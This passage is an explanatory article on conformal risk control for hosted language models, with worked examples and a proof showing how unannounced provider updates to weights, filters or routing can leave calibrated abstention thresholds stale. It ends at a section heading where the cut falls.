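# Conformal risk control when a language model behind an API is updated without notice

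## Conformal risk control for a language model reached through an API

Conformal risk control (CRC) is a statistical procedure for deciding how cautious a machine-learning system has to be. A developer runs the system on examples with known right answers and computes a threshold from its mistakes. With that threshold, the expected loss on the next example is provably at most a level the developer chose beforehand. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and showed that this guarantee doesn't require a large sample, a particular data distribution or knowledge of how the model works. It does require the next example to resemble the earlier ones, in a precise sense explained below.

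Conformal risk control (CRC) needs only a model's outputs, which makes it attractive for language models that a developer cannot inspect. A hosted model runs on its provider's machines. The developer's program sends it text through an API (application programming interface), which fixes the form of requests and responses, and receives text back, sometimes with the probabilities that the model assigned to its words. The developer has no access to the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour, or to the filters, hidden instructions and serving software around them. The provider can change any of these parts after the developer has computed the CRC threshold, and may not announce the change. The developer may then keep using a threshold that was computed for an earlier version of the system.

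### The rule and the theorem

Write n for the number of labelled examples. Together with the model's outputs on them, they form the calibration set. The threshold λ is a setting that makes the system more cautious as it rises, and L_i(λ) is the loss on example i at that setting. The developer chooses the loss, within limits. It must never go up when λ goes up, it must stay at or below some ceiling B, and there has to be a most cautious setting at which it is no higher than the target α, the highest expected loss the developer will accept. For a system that can decline to answer, "always abstain" is such a setting. (The theorem also asks for right-continuity in λ, a technicality that disappears if λ comes from a finite list of values.)

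The rule is then to take the smallest λ that satisfies

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

and to fall back on the most cautious setting if no λ does. The extra B in the numerator stands in for the next example, whose loss nobody knows yet but which cannot be worse than B. Some papers write the same rule as "average calibration loss at most α − (B − α)/n", which looks different and isn't.

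Call the chosen threshold λ̂. The theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues states that if the n calibration examples and the next one are exchangeable, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\right] \le \alpha.$$

Random variables are exchangeable when their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) informally describes such a sequence as equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a fixed pool of questions are also exchangeable but not independent, so exchangeability is somewhat weaker than the usual assumption of independent, identically distributed data. For a language model, each example must include the model's output as well as the question and its right answer, so a change of model can affect whether the examples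 are exchangeable.

This guarantee holds for any finite n, but a small n makes the rule more cautious. With α = 0.05 and B = 1, a system with eighteen examples has to abstain on everything, because the B term contributes 1/19, which exceeds 0.05. With nineteen, the rule can select a less cautious setting, but only one that produced no losses. With about a thousand, the B term hardly matters. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n+1) if the examples are independent and the losses are non-negative and have zero probability of jumping at any given value of λ, so under these conditions the expected loss is close to α when n is large.

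### A question-answering tool

Suppose a company builds a question-answering tool on a hosted model. For each question, the tool obtains an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, which might come from the token probabilities or from how often repeated samples agree. If the confidence is at least λ, the tool gives the answer. Otherwise it abstains, and a person takes over. The loss is 1 when the tool gives a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, including when it abstains, so B = 1. The company sets α = 0.05, labels n = 999 questions, and considers λ = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, plus a setting at which the tool always abstains.

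If the model answers all 999 questions, it gets 150 wrong. The rule allows at most 49 wrong answers, since (49 + 1)/1000 = 0.05. The tool gives 49 wrong answers at λ = 0.80 and more at 0.79, so CRC selects 0.80.

| At λ = 0.80 | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool answers | 550 | 49 | 599 |
| Tool abstains | 299 | 101 | 400 |
| Total | 849 | 150 | 999 |

Of the 400 answers the tool withholds, 299 were right. A confidence score that ranked every wrong answer below every right one would have withheld only 101, and a score of pure noise would have withheld about two thirds of all answers. The theorem covers all three cases. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that conformal guarantees in general hold however bad the score is, but whether the result is useful depends on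 the score.

### What the 5% is an average of

The theorem's guarantee holds only on average over random draws of both the calibration set and the next question.

Take the calibration set first. The company draws one set, computes one threshold and lives with it. That threshold has some true rate of wrong answers, and the theorem bounds only the average of this rate over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. The spread around the average is known for conformal prediction, an older method that outputs a set of candidate answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one with probability at least 1 − α. Conformal prediction is the special case of CRC in which the loss is 1 if the set misses the right answer and 0 otherwise, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the two rules then choose the same threshold. (CRC's contribution is to allow graded losses as well, such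 as the fraction of a tumour's pixels that a segmentation misses.)

The tool's loss is also either 0 or 1, and the same calculation applies if we treat confidence as continuous. With the example's numbers, the formula from Angelopoulos and Bates gives a Beta(50, 950) distribution for the true error rate. Its mean is 5%, and about 95% of calibration sets lead to a rate between roughly 3.7% and 6.4%. A little under half lead to a rate above 5%. A true rate of 5.6% therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, which matters later when distinguishing an unlucky calibration set from a changed model.

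An experiment on real questions gave similar results. Angelopoulos and colleagues ran CRC on Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers from Wikipedia, using 2,500 calibration examples, a loss based on word overlap with the right answer, and a target of 0.3. Over 1,000 random splits into calibration and test data, the mean loss was 0.2996 with a standard deviation of 0.015, so individual splits fell on both sides of the target.

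The bound for the next question is an average over everyone who might ask it. If one question in twenty comes from the payroll department, the tool could get every payroll question wrong and everything else right, and still have a 5% rate of wrong answers. Angelopoulos and Bates give a similar example with two groups of people, and note that a guarantee for every individual input is impossible in general without further assumptions. A developer can calibrate separately for each group known in advance, but this takes enough labelled examples from each.

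### Guarantees for the threshold actually in use

A developer who wants more than a near-even chance that the realised threshold keeps the risk within α can ask for a stronger guarantee. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, say a procedure controls the risk at level (α, δ) if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the true expected loss of the resulting system is at most α. They suggest thinking of δ as about 10%. Their procedure replaces the average calibration loss with an upper confidence bound on the true loss, and lowers λ only as long as that bound stays under α. It needs a loss that never rises with λ and independent examples from one distribution, whereas CRC needs only exchangeable examples.

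For the tool, CRC allowed 49 wrong answers among the 999. With δ = 0.1, the limit drops to 40 under the exact binomial bound, which Bates and colleagues recommend for losses that are 0 or 1, and to 16 under Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest textbook bound. The gap between 40 and 16 comes entirely from the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality, so a reader comparing two systems with guarantees should check which bound each one used.

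The procedure in *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives the same kind of high-probability guarantee without requiring the loss to fall as λ rises. For each candidate λ, it uses the calibration data to test the hypothesis that the risk exceeds α, and it keeps the values of λ for which it rejects that hypothesis. It either corrects for testing many values or tests them in an order fixed beforehand and stops at the first hypothesis it fails to reject.

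*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of guarantee in one system that checks medical summaries written by a language model. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, scores how well the source supports each sentence of the summary, and the system flags sentences with low scores for a clinician. CRC sets the flagging threshold so that the probability of a document containing any unflagged unsupported sentence is at most 15%. For omissions, where two thresholds interact, the system uses Learn then Test with 95% confidence. Across five datasets, the mean failure rate on held-out documents was between 5.7% and 12.8% for unsupported sentences and between 2.0% and 10.4% for omissions. The thresholds depend on scores from GPT-5-mini, so a change in that model could affect their validity even if the model writing the summaries stayed the same.

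### Errors among the questions answered

In the table above, 49 of the 599 answers given are wrong, or 8.2%. This is well over the 5% target but consistent with the guarantee, because CRC bounds the share of *all* questions that end in a wrong answer. A user who sees only the answers probably cares more about the share of *answers* that are wrong, usually called the selective error rate. It equals the first share divided by the fraction of questions answered, so the gap between the two can grow as the tool abstains more.

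Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, keep the two apart carefully. They apply CRC with exactly the tool's loss to models that sample sixteen chains of reasoning and take a weighted vote, with the winner's share of the vote as the confidence. On difficult competition mathematics with the open model Qwen3-8B and a target of 10%, their system gave a wrong answer on 9.4% of problems, averaged over twenty splits. It answered only 55% of the problems, and 16.8% of those answers were wrong. (Of the five combinations of model and benchmark in that comparison, one came out slightly above the target, at 10.7%. They put this down to variation between splits.)

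CRC cannot simply use the selective error rate instead, because that rate can rise with λ. Suppose a slightly higher threshold withholds one more answer, which was correct. The tool still gives 49 wrong answers, but out of 598 instead of 599, so the rate rises. For losses that can rise with λ, the CRC rule can fail, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to B. Learn then Test can control the selective error rate, and the paper demonstrates this on image classification.

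*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee, which holds in expectation. It assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right one and α to an abstention. Keeping the expected loss at or below α is then the same as keeping the selective error rate at or below α. The expected loss can exceed α by at most 2·max(α, 1 − α)·E[K]/(n+1), where K is the largest number of places the chosen threshold moves along the examples, sorted by confidence, when one example is removed. With the tool's α and n, this is 0.0019 for each unit of E[K], or about 0.3 percentage points on the selective error rate if the tool answers 60% of questions. K should be small if the confidence score ranks answers sensibly, but may not be if it ranks them poorly.

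Papers on language models use the name "conformal risk control" (CRC) for several of these guarantees. Gu and colleagues use it in the original sense, for control of the expected loss over all questions. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses it for a bound on the error among emitted outputs that holds with probability 1 − δ. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes CRC more clearly from methods that control the error rate among accepted answers. Because the name is ambiguous, it helps to check whether the denominator is all questions or only those answered, whether the bound holds on average or with a stated probability, and what has to stay fixed between calibration and use. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) is unusually explicit about what has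 to stay fixed, since its setup begins with a "frozen deployed LLM".

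## What exchangeability requires of the served model

For a model behind an API, "frozen" has to cover the whole served model, meaning everything that turns a request into a response, including the routing of requests to machines. A silent update is any change to the served model that alters its behaviour and that the provider doesn't announce. A threshold is stale if a developer computed it before the update and still uses it afterwards. The short proof of the CRC theorem shows what guarantee a stale threshold loses.

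### The proof

Angelopoulos and colleagues treat each example as a curve L_i that gives the loss at every threshold λ. In the tool, a wrong answer with confidence 0.83 has a loss of 1 up to λ = 0.83 and 0 beyond it, while a right answer has a loss of 0 everywhere. The developer has n of these curves and wants to bound the expected loss of the next one, L_{n+1}, at the chosen threshold λ̂.

The proof starts from a threshold that nobody could compute. Imagine knowing all n + 1 curves, and let λ′ be the smallest setting at which their average is at most α. (There always is one, because at the most cautious setting every loss is at most α.) Because the real rule has B in place of the unknown loss,

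$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_{n+1}(\lambda)}{n+1} \le \frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1},$$

so any setting that passes the real rule also passes the imaginary one. Hence λ̂ is at least as high as λ′. If no setting passes the real rule, λ̂ is the most cautious setting, which is at least as high as λ′ anyway. Losses never rise with λ, so L_{n+1}(λ̂) ≤ L_{n+1}(λ′).

It remains to show that the expected value of L_{n+1}(λ′) is at most α. Put all n + 1 curves in a bag, so that their order is lost. λ′ depends only on the average of the curves, and an average is the same in any order, so the contents of the bag determine λ′. If the examples are exchangeable, each curve in the bag is equally likely to be the last one. Given the bag, the expected loss of the last one is therefore the plain average,

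$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{n+1}(\lambda') \mid \text{bag}\right] = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} L_i(\lambda') \le \alpha,$$

where the inequality is just the definition of λ′ (plus right-continuity, which makes it hold at λ′ itself and not only just above). This is true for every bag, so it is true on average over bags, and the theorem follows.

The proof uses exchangeability only once, to claim that each curve in the bag is equally likely to be the last. The earlier steps are arithmetic and hold for n + 1 curves from any source, as long as the curves never rise or exceed B.

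### Where a silent update breaks the proof

Each curve depends on the served model, because both the tool's answer and its confidence come from that model. If model f is served during calibration and model g answers the next question, the bag holds n curves made with f and one made with g. The arithmetic still holds, since g's curve also stays below B and never rises. But even if users keep asking the same kinds of questions, the last curve comes from a different model, so the curves in the bag are no longer equally likely to be the one for the next question.

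Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, write down what replaces them. Without any assumption of exchangeability, the probability that item i of the bag came last is

$$\frac{\text{total probability of the orderings that put item } i \text{ last}}{\text{total probability of all orderings}}.$$

Exchangeability makes all orderings equally probable, and the fraction becomes 1/(n+1). To see what happens otherwise, sort the tool's curves into two kinds: those that produce a loss at λ = 0.80 and those that don't. Suppose 5% of f's curves produce a loss there and 15% of g's do. Take a bag of 1,000 curves in which 50 produce a loss. Under exchangeability the last one does so with probability 5%. With f for the first 999 and g for the last, each of the 50 is about 3.35 times as likely to be last as each of the other 950, and the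 probability comes to 15%. (If the developer knew these ratios, they could reweight the old data, but that requires information about g.)

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) proves that a conformal guarantee holds for any system, however biased, and explains that the proof needs exchangeability only of the questions and their acceptable answers. But the same fixed system must produce both the calibration scores and the next score. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover calibrating on one system and deploying another, and Mouzouni lists an update between calibration and deployment among the ways exchangeability fails. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) assumes in its setup that any trained model inside the loss stays fixed and that the examples are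 exchangeable given the data used to train it.

### Losing the guarantee without raising the risk

Exchangeability is sufficient for the bound but not necessary. If an update breaks exchangeability, the theorem gives no bound on the risk after the update, but the risk hasn't necessarily increased. For example, if the updated model g makes the same mistakes as the original model f but with slightly lower confidence, the tool abstains more often and gives fewer wrong answers.

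There is a simple condition under which a stale threshold stays safe. Let R_f(λ) and R_g(λ) be the expected losses of the two served models on a new question at a fixed setting λ, and suppose that the questions are independent draws from one distribution throughout. The stale threshold λ̂ depends only on the calibration set, so it is independent of the next question. If R_g(λ) ≤ R_f(λ) at every λ, then

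$$\mathbb{E}\left[L^g_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[R_g(\hat\lambda)\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[R_f(\hat\lambda)\right] \le \alpha.$$

The last inequality is the original theorem, applied to f. Strictly, the comparison only has to hold at settings that calibration might have chosen. (If the questions are exchangeable but not independent, as when a developer draws them without replacement from a small pool, it has to hold for the next question given the calibration set.)

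Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, prove a similar result for a different mismatch, errors in the calibration labels. Their scores measure how badly an answer fits the model's prediction. The guarantee still holds if the calibration scores are at least as likely as the future ones to exceed any given value. In one experiment, they calibrated on images that each had a single annotator's label, which differed from the majority vote of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of images. They aimed for sets that contained the majority label 90% of the time and got about 93%, so the sets were more cautious than necessary even though exchangeability failed. They also show that no such guarantee is possible in general without a condition on the errors.

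Higher accuracy in the new version does not guarantee that the condition on R_g holds, because accuracy determines R_g only at λ = 0, where the tool answers every question. Suppose f gets 150 of the 999 questions wrong, 49 of them with a confidence of at least 0.80, and g gets 100 wrong, 80 of them with a confidence of at least 0.80. Accuracy rises from 85% to 90%, but at λ = 0.80 the share of questions that end in a wrong answer also rises, from 4.9% to 8.0%.

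There is some evidence that confidence changes separately from accuracy. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, fine-tuned open models on one task after another while keeping the old conformal thresholds. They measured coverage, which is how often the prediction set contains the right answer. For Pythia-1.4B, changes in accuracy explained only 18% of the variance in coverage changes, while the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of the scores explained 89%. Fine-tuning a small model on a series of benchmarks isn't the same as a provider's update, but a developer still shouldn't infer from "better on benchmarks" in a release note that the threshold is safe.

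In the worst case, g answers every question wrongly with confidence 1. Its loss is then 1, the maximum B, at every threshold except "always abstain", where it is 0, so g satisfies all the other conditions of the theorem. Unless the developer's threshold is "always abstain", the expected loss is therefore B, whatever the target α or the size of the calibration set. A million examples from f would let the developer estimate R_f almost exactly but would give no information about R_g.

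No provider would knowingly ship such a model, but the tool could meet something like it. Suppose the confidence is the agreement among repeated samples, and an update changes the format of the answers so that the company's parser misreads them all in the same way. The samples then agree perfectly on a wrong answer. (For smaller changes, the size of the change limits the rise in risk, and a later section works out the bounds.)

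### Sampling noise and fixed routing

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different calls. The examples are still exchangeable if each call makes its random draws independently and from the same distribution, because the draws count as part of the example, along with the question and the right answer. Mouzouni's proof uses this fact. The served model therefore has to keep the same distribution of responses to each question, though individual responses can vary.

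Serving also adds noise. Providers process requests in batches, which Mouzouni names as one reason why repeated samples of an answer may be correlated. With K samples and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective number of samples is about K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ), so ten samples with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones. This makes the confidence score less informative, but the guarantee still holds if the noise behaves the same way during calibration and in use. The noise may differ if a company runs all 999 calibration questions in one burst at night and serves its users at midday.

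Mouzouni lists both batching and drift between model versions during data collection as sources of correlated samples, and concludes that the correlation leaves the conformal guarantee unaffected. This seems right for batching, but it is too reassuring for version drift, which makes the scores of later questions differ in distribution from those of earlier ones, so the scores are not exchangeable.

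Suppose the provider routes each request to variant A with probability 0.8 and to variant B with probability 0.2, independently of all other requests. The choice of variant is then one more random draw within each example, so CRC remains valid even though two models are in service and nobody outside the company knows which one answered.

Conformal risk control bounds the risk of the mixture. If A has a risk of 3% at the threshold and B has 13%, the mixture has 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 13% = 5%, and the theorem allows B's 13%. Shihab and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a single threshold calibrated on several pooled tasks, where the guarantee covers the pool but not each task. The payroll example showed the same for groups of questions, and *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out that the procedure cannot detect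 such a failure.

The draws also have to be independent. Some routing is sticky, so a session stays on the variant it first reached. A company that calibrates in a single session may get all 999 outputs from variant A, while next week's users reach variant B in one session out of five. Although the long-run shares are fixed, the calibration examples resemble each other more than they resemble the next example.

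### Shares that drift, and a change during calibration

The shares of requests going to each variant can also change while both variants stay the same. In August 2025, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a version that could take in longer texts. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* puts the affected share at about 0.8% from August 5 and at 16% at the peak on August 31, after a change in load balancing. The routing was also sticky, meaning that a user's later requests were likely to go to the same servers. InfoQ (2025) reported that users at first mistook the inconsistency caused by this and two other infrastructure bugs for normal variation.

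To see how such a shift could affect CRC, suppose the tool's risk is 25% on the wrong servers (an invented number). A developer who calibrated to an overall risk of 5% in early August would have had a risk of about 4.8% on the right servers. With 16% of requests sent to the wrong servers, the overall risk is 0.84 × 4.8% + 0.16 × 25%, or about 8%. The served model has changed even though neither set of servers has, because routing is part of the served model.

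Collecting and labelling 999 answers takes time, so an update may also fall in the middle of calibration. Say that f produced the first 500 outputs, with 10 wrong answers at λ = 0.80, and g produced the remaining 499, with 39 wrong answers. The total is 49, so CRC accepts 0.80. CRC has then controlled roughly the average risk of the two models, but all future questions go to g, which gives a wrong answer about 7.8% of the time.

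A developer who knows when the change happened can discard the outputs from the old model, f, and apply the rule to the 499 from the new model, g. The rule then allows 24 wrong answers. Without the date, the developer can't separate the two sets. Shuffling the calibration data won't help, because the shuffle doesn't include the next example.

### When only the scorer or the judge changes

The answering model may stay the same while another hosted part changes, such as the GPT-5-mini scorer in the medical-summary checker. If an update to the scorer adds 0.05 to every confidence score, the answers and their ranking stay the same, so a developer who tracks accuracy, or how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, would see no change. But a threshold of 0.80 would now let through every answer that used to score 0.75 or more.

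Mouzouni's method asks for several answers to each question and counts how many agree. For free-form answers, this requires judging whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, and for some tasks GPT-4.1 makes that judgment. Mouzouni argues that at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness, GPT-4.1 is a fixed deterministic function, comparable to running code or matching a text pattern. This is true only while the provider keeps serving the same GPT-4.1, whereas a pattern in a company's own code changes only when someone at the company changes it. Mouzouni also argues that mistakes in these judgments make the prediction sets larger but leave the guarantee valid, which again requires GPT-4.1 to make the same kinds of mistakes in use as in calibration. The paper recommends deterministic methods such as extracting a number or running code wherever feasible,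 to avoid bias, and silent updates are another good reason to use them.

If a judge only marks the calibration answers as right or wrong, the marking is finished before the tool goes live, so a later change to the judge doesn't affect the tool's behaviour or its true error rate. However, CRC bounds the loss as that judge measured it. Similarly, Einbinder and colleagues note that calibration on noisy labels guarantees coverage of equally noisy future labels, and that covering the correct labels requires a further condition. If the company later audits the tool with an updated judge, the measured error rate may rise or fall because of the judge alone.

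### Does random timing restore the symmetry?

A developer doesn't know when the next update will come. One might argue that its timing is therefore random, so no position in the sequence of examples is special and the order shouldn't matter.

A one-way update from f to g breaks exchangeability even if its date is random. Suppose exactly one update falls among the n + 1 examples, equally likely in any of the n gaps between them. The first example always comes from f and the last from g, so they have different distributions, whereas exchangeable examples must each have the same distribution. If 999 curves come from f and one from g, exchangeability would give g's curve a 1/1000 chance of being last, but it is certain to be last because f never returns. Both Prinster and colleagues and *WATCH* (2025) informally explain exchangeability as a distribution that doesn't vary over time, which a one-way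 change violates whenever it happens.

What if the provider switches back and forth, so that f and g are each in service half the time in the long run? Now each example, taken alone, has the same distribution as every other. This still isn't enough. Calibration takes a few days, so its outputs probably all come from one version, and a question some months later is equally likely to reach either. Half of the time the versions match, and the risk is about 5%. A quarter of the time the developer has calibrated on f and the tool runs on g, and a quarter of the time it's the other way round. If g is the overconfident one, the risks in these two cases might be 25% and 0.5%. The overall average is then

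$$\tfrac12 \cdot 5\% + \tfrac14 \cdot 25\% + \tfrac14 \cdot 0.5\% \approx 8.9\%.$$

The two mismatches don't cancel, because a risk can fall below 5% by at most five points but can exceed it by ninety-five.

### Earlier versions as calibration data

In that last case the versions are exchangeable even though the individual examples aren't. This suggests that a developer with labelled outputs from many past versions could measure how much versions differ and allow for similar variation in the next one.

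*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) defines hierarchical exchangeability, which requires that the joint distribution stay the same when whole groups swap places and when examples swap places within a group. For a hosted model, a group would be all the examples that one version answered. In the paper's example, the groups are classrooms, and the aim is to predict the test score of a child from a classroom not yet sampled. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar assumption and applies its methods to measurements from electrodes with differing characteristics.

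The idea carries over to CRC with little work. Suppose there are K earlier versions. Average the loss curves within each version, so that version k contributes a single curve L̄_k(λ). These K curves and the corresponding curve for the next version are exchangeable. They also stay below B and never rise, so the CRC theorem applies to them as if each version were one example. The rule is to take the smallest λ with

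$$\frac{\bar L_1(\lambda)+\dots+\bar L_K(\lambda)+B}{K+1} \le \alpha.$$

The theorem then bounds the expected average loss of the new version. Since examples within a version are exchangeable, the same bound holds for the first question the new version answers. Lee and colleagues' rule for prediction sets has the same form. It puts a weight of 1/(K+1) on each known group and another 1/(K+1) on an infinitely bad score that stands in for the unseen group.

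The arithmetic for that stand-in is the same as for single examples, so with B = 1 and α = 0.05 a developer needs at least 19 earlier versions before the tool may answer anything, and with exactly 19, none may have made an error at the chosen setting. Labelling more questions per version doesn't reduce that minimum, since K counts versions.

| Earlier versions | B term alone | Highest average error rate the rule accepts |
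|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | None (always abstain) |
| 19 | 5.0% | 0% |
| 39 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 99 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

A weaker guarantee needs fewer calibration environments. Duchi and colleagues also construct sets that cover a fraction 1 − α of the examples in a new environment with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1, nine calibration environments are enough, and their rule then uses the strictest of the nine thresholds. For the tool, this would leave up to a 10% chance that the new version exceeds the 5% target, with no limit on how far, so the guarantee doesn't bound the expected loss at 5%.

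Without some assumption about how versions relate to one another, we can't set a useful threshold for an untested version. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) computes each group's threshold only from that group's examples and gives a group with no examples the most cautious setting. If each version is treated as a group, the system abstains on every question for a version that nobody has tested yet.

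The assumption that versions are exchangeable is also hard to believe. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) requires that nothing about a group's identity distinguishes the test group from the others beforehand. Classrooms in a city might satisfy this, but versions of a commercial model arrive in order, each usually built to improve on the last, and the test group is always the newest version. In practice, the developer also has to know which version produced each output to average the losses within each version, and a silent update hides that information.

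Mallick and colleagues extend the method to the case where a few labelled examples from the new group are available. This reduces the weight on the infinitely bad score, though perhaps not by enough to matter here. With ten earlier versions and 200 labelled questions for each, their formula needs 133 labelled answers from the new version to give a non-trivial 95% prediction set. Ordinary conformal prediction, calibrated on the new version alone, needs 19.

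## What providers promise about versions and what they change

A developer selects a version of a hosted model by putting its name in each request. Some names are aliases, which the provider may point to newer versions. Others are snapshots, each a name, often ending in a date, for one fixed version. OpenAI's `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` is a snapshot, while its `chat-latest` is an alias for a model that ChatGPT currently uses. A threshold computed on an alias can go stale within weeks: OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) has six entries for `chat-latest` between May 5 and November 24, 2026. In August, OpenAI also changed what the alias stands for, from the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT to the latest model available to paying subscribers. (It recommends other models for production use.)

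A model's name doesn't always show whether it refers to a fixed version or an alias that can change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists only one snapshot, the undated `gpt-6-astra`. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used undated names for fixed versions since the Claude 4.6 generation, alongside aliases that "update over time". It also reports ten documented releases in nineteen months under one DeepSeek name, `deepseek-chat`. At that rate, a developer would need about three years to collect the 19 earlier versions needed to calibrate across versions.

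Users can't tell from a snapshot's release date when an alias will start pointing to it. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a user complained that `gpt-4o` still didn't point to a snapshot released six months earlier.

### What can change behind a fixed name

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes after release into three layers. The model layer is the weights, which a provider can change by further training, by distillation (training one model to imitate another) or by quantisation (storing the weights with less numerical precision to save memory and time). The system layer consists of everything around the weights, such as the system prompt (hidden instructions that precede the user's text), filters, document retrieval, tools, routing, the tokenizer that splits text into pieces, and the computation allowed for each answer. The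 surface layer covers differences between a provider's chatbot and its API, so a developer who tests questions in the chat window may be testing a different system from the one behind the API.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) collects dated examples of such changes from providers' documentation. Together with other sources, it gives at least one example of a change to most parts of the served model. System prompts are missing from the table because outsiders usually can't inspect them.

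| Part | Documented case | Source | Possible effect on the question-answering tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | From October 8, 2026, Google answered requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` with `gemini-3.8-flash` | Facchini | New answers and new confidences |
| Quantisation | Together AI serves `gpt-oss-120b` in a 4-bit format; Groq doesn't disclose the format it uses for the same model | Abraham and Bucknall | Shifted token probabilities |
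| Safety filter | Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 on July 1, 2026 with a new filter and unchanged weights | Facchini | Refusals in place of answers |
| Routing | In August 2025, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers | Anthropic's postmortem | A different mixture of variants |
| Serving software | On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encode images | OpenAI | Different answers to questions with images |

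In the quantisation case, the model differs between two hosts rather than changing over time, but the consequence is the same for a company that moves its tool from one host to the other.

The effect of a new safety filter depends on the tool's code. Suppose the filter blocks 3% of questions, all of which the model used to answer correctly. If the tool treats a refusal as an abstention, its rate of wrong answers stays at 4.9%. If the parser counts a refusal as an answer, and all the repeated samples are refusals, the tool gives a wrong answer with full confidence, and the rate rises to 7.9%.

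Providers announce some changes to their serving software. On February 3, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 ran about 40% faster on an improved serving system, with the same weights. In September, it released a fix for images three days after GPT-6 Sol and Luna went on sale, which made any threshold calibrated on image questions during those three days out of date. OpenAI advised customers with image inputs to rerun their evaluations after this fix, but had told them no action was required after a similar fix to GPT-5.4 in March. A user of conformal risk control should recalibrate in both cases, because better image understanding doesn't guarantee fewer errors above the threshold.

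### What the documentation promises

OpenAI's clearest promise is about the weights. After the company cut the price of its o3 model in June 2025, Ted Sanders, a research manager there, wrote that the weights were the same and not quantised. He added that a changed model would get a new name, with the explicit exception of `chatgpt-4o-latest`. The GPT-6 Astra page goes further and describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". A post in the forum thread on aliases contains even stronger wording, apparently from OpenAI's GPT-4-era documentation: "we won't make changes that impact the outputs".

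Taken literally, that would rule out any change in serving that alters a response. But *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), an OpenAI guide, already allowed for such changes by stating that the numerical configuration of the company's servers may change "a few times a year". Facchini found a similar caveat in OpenAI's documentation in October 2026.

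The 2023 guide also introduced `system_fingerprint`, an identifier in each response for the combination of weights, infrastructure and settings that produced it. This is close to what a CRC user needs, since the developer could store the fingerprint with every calibration answer and recalibrate when a new one appeared. The forum post *AI model fingerprints are not unique* reports four calls to a single GPT-3.5 name, which returned one fingerprint three times and another once. The field is harder to use in practice when several configurations are in service at once, because an unfamiliar fingerprint may belong to a rare old configuration rather than an update. OpenAI's *Chat* reference page now labels the field "deprecated".

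For the other providers, Facchini read the documentation, policies and contracts of Google, Mistral, DeepSeek, Anthropic and the host Together AI, along with OpenAI's, as they stood on October 29, 2026. Four of the six firms offer names for fixed versions. Only Anthropic promises without restrictions that the version stays the same, and even this promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. It therefore covers the weights but leaves out much of what a CRC threshold depends on. None of the contracts guarantees a stable model or notice of changes. (Facchini classified the 43 passages alone, with help from a language model, but published the list so that others can check it.)

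Notice periods mainly concern retirement. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, customers get at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants and perhaps two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires less. Anthropic promises 60 days in its documentation. Google states no minimum for stable versions. Facchini could compare policy with practice in two cases, a GPT-4.1 snapshot and a Mistral model, and both got three months' notice instead of the six the policy called for. OpenAI did give six months for the GPT-5 snapshots scheduled for shutdown on December 11, 2026. A provider can keep to its notice period and still change the filter or serving software of a model that remains available.

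A versioned name can also stay in use after its model is replaced. Google released `gemini-3.7-flash` on August 13, 2026 and redirected the name to the next version eight weeks later. Google recorded this in its changelog, but Facchini notes that the API response didn't indicate the change. For a company that doesn't read the changelog, this is effectively an update without notice.

### How much an outsider can check

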